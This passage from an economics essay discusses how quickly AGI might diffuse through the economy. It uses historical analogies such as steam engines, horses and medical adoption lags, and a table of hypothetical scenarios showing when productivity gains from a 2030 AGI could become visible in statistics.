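Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, based a forecast for AI on comparisons with much larger changes. In a 2024 essay for his newsletter, Roots of Progress, he imagined someone who saw Newcomen's steam engine in 1712 and predicted that engines would replace horses. The prediction would have been right, but two hundred years later farmers were still ploughing with horses. Engines first had to become more efficient, turn wheels smoothly and weigh less. Even then, steam engines were too heavy for most fields, and tractors became common only after engineers developed the internal combustion engine.

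The number of horses rose for a long time after railways began carrying goods between towns, because people needed horses to move the goods to and from the stations. Anyone who judged the effect of engines by the horse population of 1860 would have concluded that engines made horses more valuable. Economists could make the same mistake about AI if it raised employment in an occupation for some years before replacing the workers.

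Crawford argues that great transitions have been getting faster. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so he guesses that the transition to AI will take decades.

Readers of the newsletter gave reasons to expect a shorter wait. News of the steam engine took years to cross the world, but anyone can now learn of an invention within hours, and AI can help people find uses for it. Crawford agreed that these differences would shorten the wait, but he still expected decades. Another reader supported him with two medical practices that needed almost no equipment. The Royal Navy took more than 40 years to issue lemon juice after James Lind had found that it cured scurvy, and doctors took more than 25 years to accept washing their hands. Being cheap and simple doesn't guarantee fast adoption, although an employer who ignored AGI would lose money, unlike a doctor who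 didn't wash his hands.

A more basic objection is that AGI may not resemble a machine that people have to fit into the economy. An educated immigrant can find a job and become useful within months because employers already know how to employ people. If an AGI could also look for work, ask questions and learn a job, its adoption might look more like immigration than electrification. The comparison is fair for learning but weaker for trust, because employers can check an immigrant's references and courts can hold a person responsible for mistakes.

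The forecast is also uncertain because two earlier transitions are not enough to establish a trend, and one reader pointed out that Crawford had not defined the end of the new one. If industrialisation took 250 years and AI is ten times faster, the transition lasts 25 years. It would end in 2037 if it began with AlexNet, or in 2055 if it begins with an AGI in 2030. Much of it could be visible long before either date.

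### Three scenarios for AGI

The rough statistical test used throughout can put dates on these possibilities. Suppose the first AGI starts running at the beginning of 2030 and halves the cost of any work it does. The year 2030 is arbitrary, and a different start would shift every date by the same amount.

| Scenario | Share of all work AGI does | Gain in productivity | Added to yearly growth | Visible in calm data | Visible in data with ordinary variation |
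|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its developer uses it | 0.006% | 0.003% | Almost nothing | Never | Never |
| Spreads like the internet, does a tenth of each user's work | 4% after 7 years | 2% | 0.3 points | About 2041 | Not for decades |
| Spreads like the internet, does half of each user's work | 21% after 7 years | 10.5% | 1.4 points | Early 2031 | Early 2033 |
| Speeds its own adoption | 50% after 3 years | 25% | 7.7 points | Early 2031 | Early 2031 |

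**Only its developer uses it.** The first row assumes a company with 10,000 employees in an economy with 160 million jobs. Even if each employee's work were worth a hundred times the average, the gain would be about 0.3 percent, too small to detect. Economists might notice the company's spending on data centres, but companies were already building those before AGI. If the developer released the system after three years, the dates in the other rows would be three years later. They might also be closer together, because the developer could have used AGI in that time to make a better and cheaper version.

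**AGI spreads at the internet's pace.** The table assumes that 42 percent of workers use AGI after seven years, as happened with the internet. The result depends mostly on how much of each user's work AGI does. If it does a tenth, a larger share than in most current use of generative AI, the effect would be undetectable for more than a decade, even in unusually steady data. That estimate also assumes that the gains keep building at the same rate after seven years.

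At half of each user's work, three years of ordinary data would be enough. Reorganisation could delay this result, as the J-curve predicts. If firms moved another one percent of their labour each year from normal production to redesigning the business, measured growth would rise by only about 0.4 points instead of 1.4. Economists would then need more than thirty years of ordinary data, or five or six years of calm data, which would move the date to about 2035. AGI could shorten the reorganisation by doing much of the redesign itself.

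**AGI speeds its own adoption.** Productivity would grow by almost 10 percent a year, more than twice the highest yearly rate between 1994 and 2018. One full year of figures, published in early 2031, would show this growth. Monthly payroll figures might show it sooner, since even a much smaller sudden improvement caused an obvious fall in paid hours in Esposito and Zhang's model. If testing and construction took most of the first year, these dates would be about a year later.

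Scott Alexander estimates how likely such a fast change is in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He defines a "diffusion gap" that starts when AI could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and ends when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under three years and a 50 percent chance that it is under ten. These are personal guesses and cover only knowledge work, but by these estimates the fast scenario is a serious possibility rather than the most likely one.

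The fast scenario also requires much less than explosive growth. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a discussion at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, one participant was quite unsure that even a system as good as people at everything and cheap to run would push economic growth above 30 percent a year. But growth of 10 percent a year would be unmistakable within a year or two.
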